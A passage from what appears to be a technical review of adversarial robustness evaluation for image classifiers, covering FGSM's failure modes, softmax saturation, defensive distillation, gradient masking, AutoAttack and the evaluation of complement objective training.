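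For a rough estimate, suppose that a linear ten-class model has thousands of inputs and that the gradients of its ten logits are independent Gaussian vectors of equal typical size. If the wrong classes all have equal probability, FGSM needs a step $\sqrt{1.8} \approx 1.34$ times the distance to the nearest boundary, so its attack at 8/255 is about as strong as a well-aimed attack at 6/255. Averaging the wrong-class gradients would therefore make FGSM miss boundaries between 6/255 and 8/255, but not one at 2/255. If a real network resists FGSM at 8/255 and has adversarial examples at 2/255, either its class gradients cancel much more than in this model or something else also contributes to the attack's failure.

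One possible reason is the model's curvature. In a linear model without limits on the inputs, FGSM always succeeds at some ε, because its step raises a weighted average of the wrong classes' scores relative to the correct class, so at least one wrong class must be gaining on it. On deep networks, FGSM can fail at every ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) observed in *DeepFool* that even very large steps left some images correctly classified.

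The DeepFool attack applies the gap ratio at each step. It estimates the distance to every wrong class, moves just far enough to reach the closest one, and repeats the process from the new point if the prediction hasn't changed. On a Network In Network model trained on CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 12% for FGSM.

This fivefold difference overstates how poor FGSM's perturbation direction is. FGSM had to use a single ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, while DeepFool could stop early on easy images. The comparison also measured the perturbations' Euclidean length, which FGSM isn't designed to minimize. The networks were ordinary ones, so the result is weak evidence about flattening in particular.

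### Aiming at one class

A targeted attack avoids the average by choosing a wrong class $t$ and raising $\ln p_t$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ln p_t = d_t - (1-p_g)\sum_{j\neq g}q_j d_j$$

When the network is confident, the second term is small and the attack follows $d_t$. In the linear example with all gaps equal to 2, $p_g$ is 0.71 and the gradient for class 1 is about (2.90, −1.10, −1.10). The signs of all three components are correct, so a single targeted step reaches the boundary at 0.4.

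The margin loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, also follows a single class, even when other classes are nearly tied with it. With gaps of 2, 2.1 and 2.1, cross-entropy still gives FGSM the direction (+, +, +), while the margin loss follows $d_1$ alone. But the class with the largest wrong logit does not always have the nearest boundary, because another class may gain on the correct one faster as the image changes.

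A random start helps by breaking the symmetry. If an iterative attack starts exactly at the example's original input, all three gaps shrink equally and the weights stay equal, so each new gradient has the same flaw as the last and taking more steps doesn't help. From a random starting point the weights differ, and if one class is far enough ahead, the attack keeps moving towards it. With ε = 0.5 and very small steps, about 45% of random starts lead to a misclassified point, so five independent starts would find one about 95% of the time.

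*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler case in which the margin loss fails. The input is a single number. Increasing it brings class 1 close to overtaking the correct class, but not past it within the budget, while decreasing it lets class 2 overtake the correct class. PGD moves in whichever direction increases the loss at its starting point. Half the random starts lead toward class 1 and fail, so two starts succeed 75% of the time, whereas targeting each wrong class once always succeeds.

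They generalise this in a theorem. For a linear model and a convex set of permitted inputs, such as the $\ell_\infty$ box, targeting every wrong class in turn always finds a worst-case perturbation. The gap between one wrong class's score and the correct class's score is a linear function of the input, so gradient ascent on it leads to the global maximum. Cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex functions that combine several classes, and gradient ascent on either can end at a maximum that is only local.

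Gowal and colleagues also generated a million random three-class linear models. PGD with two random starts fooled 96.16% of the models that a permitted perturbation could fool. It fooled 92.39% of those where such a perturbation could produce only one of the two wrong classes. Targeting both wrong classes fooled every model that could be fooled.

The theorem doesn't extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct nonlinear cases where ordinary PGD does better. Targeting every class also takes more computation, which is a problem with a thousand classes, so they suggest targeting only the classes with the largest logits. This is riskier on a network whose wrong-class logits have been flattened, because they give little indication of which classes the attacker can ignore.

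### When the computer rounds the gradient to zero

In exact arithmetic, the factor $1-p_g$ doesn't affect FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by a millionth leaves its signs unchanged, so FGSM produces the same image, whereas attacks that take steps in proportion to the gradient barely move when it is tiny. Softmax saturation, where $p_g$ is so close to 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes, can therefore stop FGSM only if the signs are lost to rounding.

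Most networks run in float32, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. Once the wrong classes' total probability falls below about $3\times10^{-8}$, $p_g$ rounds to exactly 1. If only one wrong class has non-negligible probability, this happens when the correct logit exceeds that class's logit by about 17.

The computed derivative for the correct logit, $p_g - 1$, is then exactly 0. The wrong-class probabilities stay nonzero because float32 can represent much smaller numbers near 0 than the differences it can distinguish near 1. The computed gradient is therefore $\sum_{j\neq g} p_j\nabla_x z_j$, the expression that Hou and colleagues use. This gradient isn't zero, but it lacks the term that pushes the correct logit down, so its direction is distorted.

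At a lead of roughly 87 to 104, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers, the wrong-class probabilities become zero as well. Every entry of the gradient is then 0. Since the sign of 0 is 0, FGSM returns the original image unchanged, and the evaluator records a correct classification.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack had very little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

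Yu and colleagues generalize this division. Before each step, they rescale the logits so that the two largest differ by $t$, then compute cross-entropy as usual. A very small $t$ shrinks the gradient along with the logits, and a large $t$ saturates the softmax. They choose the $t$ that maximizes the gradient's leading term, which is about 1.28 when there is only one wrong class.

On the same defence at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 79.12% under a 100-step attack with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.12% with their rescaled loss. The plain margin loss reduced accuracy about as far, to 40.07%, because it uses the logits directly, without the softmax. AutoAttack reduced it to 39.77%. About half of the apparent robustness under cross-entropy came from the choice of attack loss.

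The other 14 CIFAR-10 defences that Yu and colleagues tested at this ε lost between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points. They attribute these losses to floating-point error too, which seems doubtful because adversarially trained networks tend to have small logit gaps, so $1-p_g$ is far from the limits of float32. They also assume a rounding error of fixed size, which is reasonable for the subtraction $p_g - 1$ but not for numbers near zero, where float32 has much finer spacing. Rescaling also changes the weights $q$. For an image with a lead below $t$, it enlarges the logits and concentrates the attack on the closest class, which could explain losses of a few points without any rounding error.

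### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. The method uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before taking exponentials. A high temperature gives softer probabilities. Training has four steps:

1. Train a "teacher" network with the softmax at temperature $T$, for example 100.
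2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, still at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Soft labels were meant to produce a smoother network that overfitted less, and the results looked good. On MNIST, the success rate of Papernot's own attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$.

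Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the change of temperature in the last step. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In their reimplementation, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the logits was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. At temperature 1, the softmax receives these logits undivided and saturates.

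They repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ again and simplifying how it chose pixels. It then succeeded on 96.4% of images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, so distillation gave no protection.

Vanishing gradients don't fully explain why the published attack failed, however. In its original form, the attack used the logits, whose gradients don't vanish. But it gave a change in a very unlikely class's logit, such as from −100 to −90, as much weight as a change in a leading class's logit, and distillation magnified these irrelevant changes. An attack that avoids the softmax can therefore still fail if it optimises the wrong quantity.

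A follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks based on a margin between logits, which succeeded on every image tested against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST, the average $\ell_\infty$ change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class was 0.18 with distillation and 0.16 without it, on a 0-to-1 scale. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, so raising the temperature had stopped weak attacks without moving the decision boundaries.

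The paper also reports an unexplained result about FGSM. FGSM failed on distilled networks at first because nearly all the gradients were zero. Dividing the logits by $T$ should have fixed this, but FGSM still failed. Rounding can't be the reason once the gradients are no longer zero. The division flattens $q$, as in the linear example, so averaging is a possible cause. But dividing 482 by 100 gives logits about as large as an ordinary network's, so the scale of the logits alone wouldn't make $q$ unusually flat. The result suggests that restoring a gradient doesn't guarantee that one step along it will be useful.

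Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found that a simple targeted version of the gradient sign method was enough to get past defensive distillation, although untargeted FGSM failed. They analysed the difference by reducing MNIST to two randomly chosen digits. With only one wrong class there is nothing to average, so this separates saturation from averaging.

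With two classes, the untargeted gradient is $(1-p_g)\,d$ and the targeted one is $p_g\,d$. They point in the same direction, so their sign steps are identical in exact arithmetic. But if $p_g$ differs from 1 by $10^{-50}$, in float32 the untargeted gradient becomes zero while the targeted one keeps nearly its full size.

Katzir and Elovici conclude, much more broadly, that blocking targeted attacks would require making the network unable to learn, since training uses the same gradients. This doesn't follow, because a defence can leave the gradient in place if it moves the decision boundary far enough from the input. Adversarially trained networks have usable gradients, yet targeted attacks still fail on many images.

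### High temperatures without distillation

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) revived part of this procedure by training networks on ordinary labels at a high temperature, without a teacher. They then tested and attacked the networks at temperature 1. The table gives their accuracies for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 for both attacks. "C&W" is an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's logit margins.

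| Training temperature | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

With a training temperature of 100, PGD removed less than one percentage point of accuracy, far less than it removes from the best adversarially trained networks. Xuan and colleagues explain this partly by the way high-temperature training places an image's representation at nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes, which leaves an untargeted attack with no clear direction. They also note that the gradient is small and that the robustness does not hold against targeted attacks.

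Saturation is probably the larger cause. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that switching a distilled network to temperature 1 saturates it, although Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at this temperature keeps the gradients at their true strength. The jump from 0.56% to 91.09% between temperatures 10 and 30 also looks like a numerical threshold. If the leads are about 10 after division by the training temperature, they are about 100 and 300 before it, and float32 begins to lose the whole gradient at a lead of around 100.

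Their plots of individual logits also suggest that the attack failed because the gradients were zero. For high-temperature networks, the logits were nearly identical before and after the attack. An attack with zero gradients leaves the logits unchanged, whereas a misdirected attack would still have lowered the correct logit, as FGSM does in the linear example.

Another difficulty for the averaging explanation is that Xuan and colleagues rescaled the distances in different networks to a common range before comparing how equal they were. The attack's weights depend on the differences between logits before any such rescaling. Two wrong classes whose logits differ by only 0.05 at temperature 100 differ by 5 at temperature 1, where one gets about 150 times the weight of the other.

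The C&W results don't establish robustness either. The C&W attack was evidently a weak version, because it left the ordinary network with 19% accuracy while PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero. The 37% accuracy under the C&W attack is therefore a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner experiment on text classification in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They took a language model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative and changed only its softmax temperature at test time. This can't change any prediction, so every adversarial example for the original model remains one for the rescaled model. A low temperature raised the model's average confidence to 99.98%. Accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%.

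The attacker then recalibrated the model, choosing a new temperature so that its confidence matched its accuracy on held-out reviews. The attacker searched for adversarial examples on the recalibrated copy and tried them on the overconfident original. Accuracy fell back to 20.5%, erasing almost all of the gain.

Unlike FGSM, these attacks try changes to words or characters and keep those that lower the model's confidence in its answer, but saturation hides which changes help. The experiment shows how scale alone can mislead an attacker, though its numbers don't apply to FGSM on images. It has only two classes, so averaging can't have contributed.

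Extreme underconfidence also interfered with the search, though less. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until the model gave almost exactly 50% to each class, accuracy under word substitution was 25.2%. Ordinary recalibration didn't remove this gain but raised accuracy to 27.6%. Choosing the temperature to make an attack succeed lowered accuracy to 20.9%.

Saturation can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues found that normalising gradients during training, a step in one published defence, made their models extremely overconfident. An otherwise ordinary model trained this way scored 53.0% under word substitution, but 21.4% after recalibration. Adding a training temperature of 200 raised the recalibrated score to 31.5%. So high-temperature training may bring some real robustness, at least for text, along with a much larger false gain.

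### Which problem could affect which training method?

Label smoothing limits saturation directly. With the ten-class targets of 0.91 and 0.01 described earlier, the loss is lowest at a lead of $\ln 91 \approx 4.5$, far below the lead of 17 at which float32 starts to distort the gradient. However, the correct class then leads every wrong class by the same amount, so averaging can still give the attack a poor direction. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, derive that label smoothing pushes these gaps towards being equal. One of their heavily smoothed networks kept 67.17% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.15% under an attack with many varied starting points.

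COT and GCE set no such limit on the lead, and both reward a correct-class probability as close to 1 as possible. Still, they seem unlikely to cause saturation on the scale of defensive distillation, because nothing in either loss makes the logits a hundred times larger. The complement gradient vanishes once the wrong classes have equal probabilities, and the remaining gradient on the correct logit shrinks in proportion to $1-p_g$.

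Ordinary training already produces fairly large logit leads. Fu and colleagues report logits from about −5 to 15 for an unsmoothed CIFAR-10 network, so some leads may exceed 17, yet PGD still reduced that network's accuracy to zero. A COT network would need to be considerably more confident than that network for rounding alone to protect it. Averaging seems a more likely cause of the one-step attack's failure, since the complement objective rewards equal weights on the wrong classes.

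## How can false robustness be told from real robustness?

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the attack missed one because the gradients were misleading. To tell which, evaluators look for results that a working attack could not produce, then try attacks that rely less on those gradients.

### Where the idea came from

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation, and his colleagues used the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. An attacker can get round such a defence by collecting the model's labels for some images, training a substitute network on them, and using the substitute to make adversarial examples for the original model. Distilled MNIST networks resisted FGSM when the attacker used the networks' own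 gradients, but FGSM examples made on a substitute succeeded at every distillation temperature tried.

Two networks were trained on FGSM examples, one with ε = 0.15 and the other with ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and both were attacked at ε = 0.3. FGSM fooled the first network on 10.12% of images when the attack was computed directly on that network and on 38.54% when it was computed on a substitute network, so the direct test greatly overstated its robustness. For the second network, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%.

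*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training alone can produce masking. Training on one-step attacks can make a network robust, or it can bend the loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step does not find an effective attack. An Inception v3 network trained this way on ImageNet mostly learned the second. A one-step attack with ε = 16/256, on a 0-to-1 scale, raised its error only from 22.0% to 26.6%. With the same ε, a random step of size ε/2 followed by a gradient step raised the error to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse direction for the first step than a random one.

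This network's gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary Inception v3, but they pointed in the wrong direction. The random step also raised the ordinary network's error, from 69.6% to 80.0%, so a modest gain from a random step isn't a sign of masking.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a narrower term, "obfuscated gradients", for defences whose design guarantees masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found them in seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. When a defence included a step with no usable derivative, they ran that step normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique called BPDA. When a defence made random choices at test time, they averaged the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). COT and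 GCE add neither kind of component to the finished network, so any masking in them would be learned, as in the Inception network.

### The warning signs

True robust accuracy $A(\varepsilon)$ can't rise as ε grows, because the larger box contains the smaller one. An attack's measured accuracy $\hat A(\varepsilon)$ can rise, but only if the attack is missing adversarial examples. For $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$,

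$$A(\varepsilon_2) \le A(\varepsilon_1) \le \hat A(\varepsilon_1)$$

so if measured accuracy is 40% at the smaller budget and 50% at the larger one, the second figure is at least 10 points too high. The first may be too high as well.

A plateau is weaker evidence of false robustness than a rise. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM levelled off on an ordinary ImageNet network, and one long step can easily overshoot. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that most black-box attacks on adversarially trained models also gained little from much larger budgets.

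When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of ε = 1 can replace the image with any other, so accuracy should be zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same solid grey. A network gives that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. An attack that leaves 30% accuracy at this budget has certainly missed adversarial examples that exist.

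If a transfer attack fools a model more often than a well-tuned white-box attack does on the same images and with the same budget, that is close to conclusive evidence of gradient masking. The white-box attacker can do everything the transfer attacker can, so the accuracy measured under the white-box attack is too high by at least the gap between the two accuracies. The same reasoning applies if random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. If neither method beats the white-box attack, that is only weak evidence of robustness, since random noise rarely fools even fragile networks and transfer attacks can fail for other reasons.

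Two further signs of masking are that a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or that extra attack steps raise measured accuracy. Both show that the iterative search is going wrong, but the cause may be a bad step size or a bug instead. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the loss at each iteration and trying a smaller step if the loss doesn't rise.

Accuracy is normally lower under PGD than under FGSM, so a large fall from one to the other isn't one of these signs. It does show that the FGSM figure was too high an estimate of robustness, which is often more important.

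A model can pass all the checks and still have an inflated score. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that its defence has 76.81% accuracy under one PGD step and 44.83% under 40. Accuracy was 70.13% on transferred examples and 0% under an unbounded attack, and sampling 100,000 random points per image found no new adversarial examples. Accuracy also fell steadily as ε grew, to 8.12% at 64/255. These results are evidence against severe masking, but AutoAttack still reduced accuracy to 39.43% at the original budget, so the 40-step PGD figure was at least 5.4 points too high. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes metrics for it.

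### Building a stronger attack

The loss is usually the first thing to change. The margin loss avoids the softmax, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_y - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the second- and third-largest logits. If the horse photograph has logits of 3, 2, 0 and 0, the DLR is −1/3. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −1/3, while the margin loss goes from −1 to −100.

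DLR has a potential weakness on networks with flattened wrong classes. Its derivative with respect to the correct logit is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DLR}}{\partial z_y} = -\frac{z_{(2)}-z_{(3)}}{(z_y-z_{(3)})^2}$$

which is zero when the two strongest wrong classes are tied. The attack then starts with no push to lower the correct logit. Croce and Hein's targeted version replaces $z_{(2)}$ with the target's logit and $z_{(3)}$ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. It has the same problem when all the wrong logits are equal. The push returns once the target pulls ahead, so the flaw may only slow the attack, but it is a reason not to rely on DLR alone against COT or GCE.

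Maximizing the plain difference $z_t - z_y$ always pushes the correct logit down. Gowal and colleagues use this difference in their multi-targeted attack, which aims each restart at a different wrong class $t$. The attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 44.03% at ε = 8/255. Gowal and colleagues also report that the usual settings for an iterative attack, cross-entropy with sign steps of about ε/10, were suboptimal on every model and dataset they had tested over the previous year. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable single choice on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between the two during one run made the attack stronger.

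The attack's starting point matters too. Restarting from random pixel noise gives the attack several chances, but small noise may barely change the logits. An output-diversified start instead gives each logit a random weight, takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum, and begins PGD from there. Different restarts then begin with different logits raised, which should help when the wrong classes are nearly tied. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) uses a simpler version of this idea to generate training examples. It adds random noise to the image before a single gradient step, to escape any gradient masking close to the original.

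Croce and Hein also automated the step size. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and first checks its progress after 22% of the iterations. At each check, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point found so far.

AutoAttack combines two forms of Auto-PGD with two other attacks:

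- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, that is all of them.
- FAB, which looks for the *smallest* perturbation that reaches each of nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It can query the model 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

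Croce and Hein ran it on 49 non-random models from published papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. These are three of the CIFAR-10 results, with ε at about 8/255:

| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
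| A replacement for the cross-entropy training loss (Pang and colleagues) | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all, which zeroes all but a layer's largest outputs | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the adversarially trained network, the gradient attacks give similar results and beat random search, as expected when gradients are useful. The second defence is more like COT and GCE because it also changes the training loss. It almost completely resists an iterative attack on cross-entropy, but the targeted DLR attack reduces its accuracy to zero. On the third defence, random search beats every gradient attack, which is one of the warning signs of false robustness.

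### Attacks designed for the defence

A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the original papers had already included adaptive attacks, but in many of them the attack had been built for an older defence and was not tailored to the new one.

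Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed why the published attack had failed, and tried the simplest gradient attack that avoided that fault, revising it if it failed. They also wanted a *consistent* loss, one whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not consistent in the toy network of Xia and colleagues, where the point with the highest loss is still correctly classified. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

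Adapting the attack to COT and GCE should be fairly easy because it requires neither BPDA nor EOT. The obvious adaptation is to use logit differences, target every wrong class and vary the starting points.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of the diagnosis. Their six indicators look at how an attack behaved:

| What the indicator detects | Usual repair |
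|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the computation fails | Use logits or a smooth approximation |
| The loss jumps about between neighbouring points | Average the gradient over random draws or nearby points |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, unsuccessful point | Return the best point |
| The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Take more steps or larger ones |
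| An example fools the attacker's stand-in model but not the target | Attack the whole defence |
| An attack with no limit on ε fails | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the third fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, where it can make accuracy rise as the number of steps increases.

The indicators were tested on 100 images per model. For defensive distillation, they flagged missing gradients, and switching the attack from probabilities to logits lowered accuracy from 95% to 1%. An ensemble originally evaluated with 10 PGD steps fell from 48% accuracy to 0% when the attack used 100. Against a defence whose class scores were nearly equal, Auto-PGD left 20% accuracy with the DLR loss but only 2% with cross-entropy.

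The unlimited-attack indicator also fired for six well-regarded robust models, on two to ten of the ten images checked. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for results at ε = 8/255, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search the small box around it well. They also warn that a model isn't proven robust just because no indicator fires.

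### How a network can resist AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced extreme gradient masking without any of the usual causes. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoising network on adversarial examples for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. Every part was differentiable, and the image also bypassed the denoising layers through a shortcut connection, a design that normally helps gradients flow.

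With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, the combined model had 91% accuracy without an attack and 88% under 50-step PGD with five restarts. AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 75%. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, reduced it to 1%, so the full AutoAttack would have revealed the false robustness. Because the front end barely changed the image, Boytsov and colleagues could also ignore it when computing gradients, and that attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

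They then defeated Square Attack by choosing at random among three such models for each prediction. The random ensemble, built from classifiers adversarially trained at 2/255, kept 90.8% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models with Square Attack added. Adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced accuracy to 18.2%.

COT and GCE networks aren't random, so this doesn't show that AutoAttack would fail on them, but it does show that a fully differentiable network can still have gradients that are almost useless to an attacker. The same models had other warning signs, including accuracy that stayed above zero at ε = 1.

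Attack evaluations can also contain errors. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used adaptive attacks to reduce the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 11% at ε = 8/255. An earlier version of their report had a bug that made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence's limit. Evaluators should check the size of the final perturbation, even when an attack succeeds.

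### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use these checks and have added some useful ones. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, replaced one defence's gradient with random noise. The attack worked about as well with the noise, so the real gradient had contributed little. This control would be easy to run on a COT network.

*Keep It Real* also argues that if a model consistently fails at large ε, its robustness at small ε is more likely to be real. Such failure is only weak evidence, because masking can be local. In the Inception network, the gradients were misleading at the original image but became useful a short distance away, which an attack with a larger budget could reach.

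*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found saturation in two networks that read marks on ballots, while a third network's accuracy did not fall steadily as ε grew. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. The loss had to be modified because the standard version needs a third logit, which a two-class network lacks.

Papers still vary in how thoroughly they check for gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector was not masking its gradients, because white-box attacks affected it while transfer attacks had almost no effect, and because the effect changed steadily as the attack went from 10 steps to 100. This is reasonable evidence that the gradients carry information, but the paper leaves the full AutoAttack for future work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no single procedure yet handles masking across deterministic, randomised, multimodal and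 agentic systems.

### Proving robustness

Certification gives a *lower* bound on robust accuracy by proving, for each image it counts, that no permitted perturbation changes the correct prediction. Together with an attack, it brackets the true value:

$$A_{\text{certified}} \le A(\varepsilon) \le A_{\text{attacked}}$$

One simple method tracks the range of values that each unit in the network can take. If a layer computes $Wx + b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $c$, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc + b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit replaces any negative end of its range with zero. The image is certified if the correct logit is larger than every wrong one throughout the final ranges.

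The ranges are often too wide because the method treats each unit separately. Suppose two units both copy the same input, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a failed certificate doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

The two bounds can come very close when training encourages tight ranges. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for certification, with a verified accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. In 2020 they judged that certified methods couldn't yet match adversarial training's measured robustness on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets.

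COT and GCE don't train networks to have tight ranges, so this method would probably certify few images at 8/255 even if the networks were fairly robust. In practice, evidence about their robustness has to come from attacks.

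## What did complement objective training achieve against FGSM?

COT lowered the error under FGSM by between 3.9 and 10.0 percentage points for all five CIFAR-10 architectures that Chen and colleagues tested. For each architecture, they attacked a baseline network trained with cross-entropy alone and a COT network, using each network's own gradients. They also ran a transfer attack, testing the COT network on the adversarial images made for the baseline. The attacks changed each input value by at most 0.1.

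| Model | Baseline error, white-box | COT error, white-box | COT error, transfer | White-box gain | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 62.23% | 52.72% | 54.96% | 9.51 | 7.27 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 65.60% | 56.17% | 59.39% | 9.43 | 6.21 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 70.24% | 61.55% | 65.83% | 8.69 | 4.41 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 59.39% | 55.53% | 57.33% | 3.86 | 2.06 |
| DenseNet-BC-121 | 65.97% | 55.99% | 62.40% | 9.98 | 3.57 |

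Better accuracy on unattacked images explains almost none of these gains. DenseNet had the largest white-box gain, but COT lowered its error on unattacked images by only 0.05 points. Chance in the choice of test images is also unlikely to explain the gains, since with 10,000 images the standard error of a difference between two of these figures is about 0.7 points. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Chen and colleagues report only one figure per model and attack.

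Some real gain is plausible. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 networks while raising ε in small increments. At each increment, most of the newly fooled images were misclassified as the class that the network had ranked second before the attack, and COT weakens that class. However, the white-box attack on COT was unusual, and its design could account for part of the improvement.

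### An attack that followed two objectives

Against the baseline, Chen and colleagues used the gradient of cross-entropy. Against COT, they used the sum of the cross-entropy gradient and the complement gradient. They describe this sum only in words. If both gradients come from the losses that COT minimises in training, the attack is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\Big[-\ln p_g - \frac{H(q)}{K-1}\Big]\Big)$$

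This attack is designed to raise cross-entropy and make the wrong-class probabilities less even. An attacker doesn't need them to be uneven, only for one wrong logit to exceed the correct one. Complement entropy, which measures how even the wrong-class probabilities are, doesn't depend on the correct logit.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the complement gradient may "push away" the cross-entropy gradient when the two combine, and that this may partly explain COT's better white-box results. If they are right, the robustness claim is weaker, because the evaluator chose to include the complement gradient in the attack. A real attacker with the network's parameters could use cross-entropy alone, which takes less computation.

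Could the complement gradient really dominate? The following is a calculation, not an experiment. Take a ten-class network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.999. Suppose one wrong class has $q = 0.2$ and the other eight have $q = 0.1$ each, so that $H = 2.164$. The components of the two gradients with respect to the logits are

| Logit | Cross-entropy | Complement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
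| Correct class | −0.0010 | 0 | −0.0010 |
| Strongest wrong class | +0.0002 | +0.0123 | +0.0125 |
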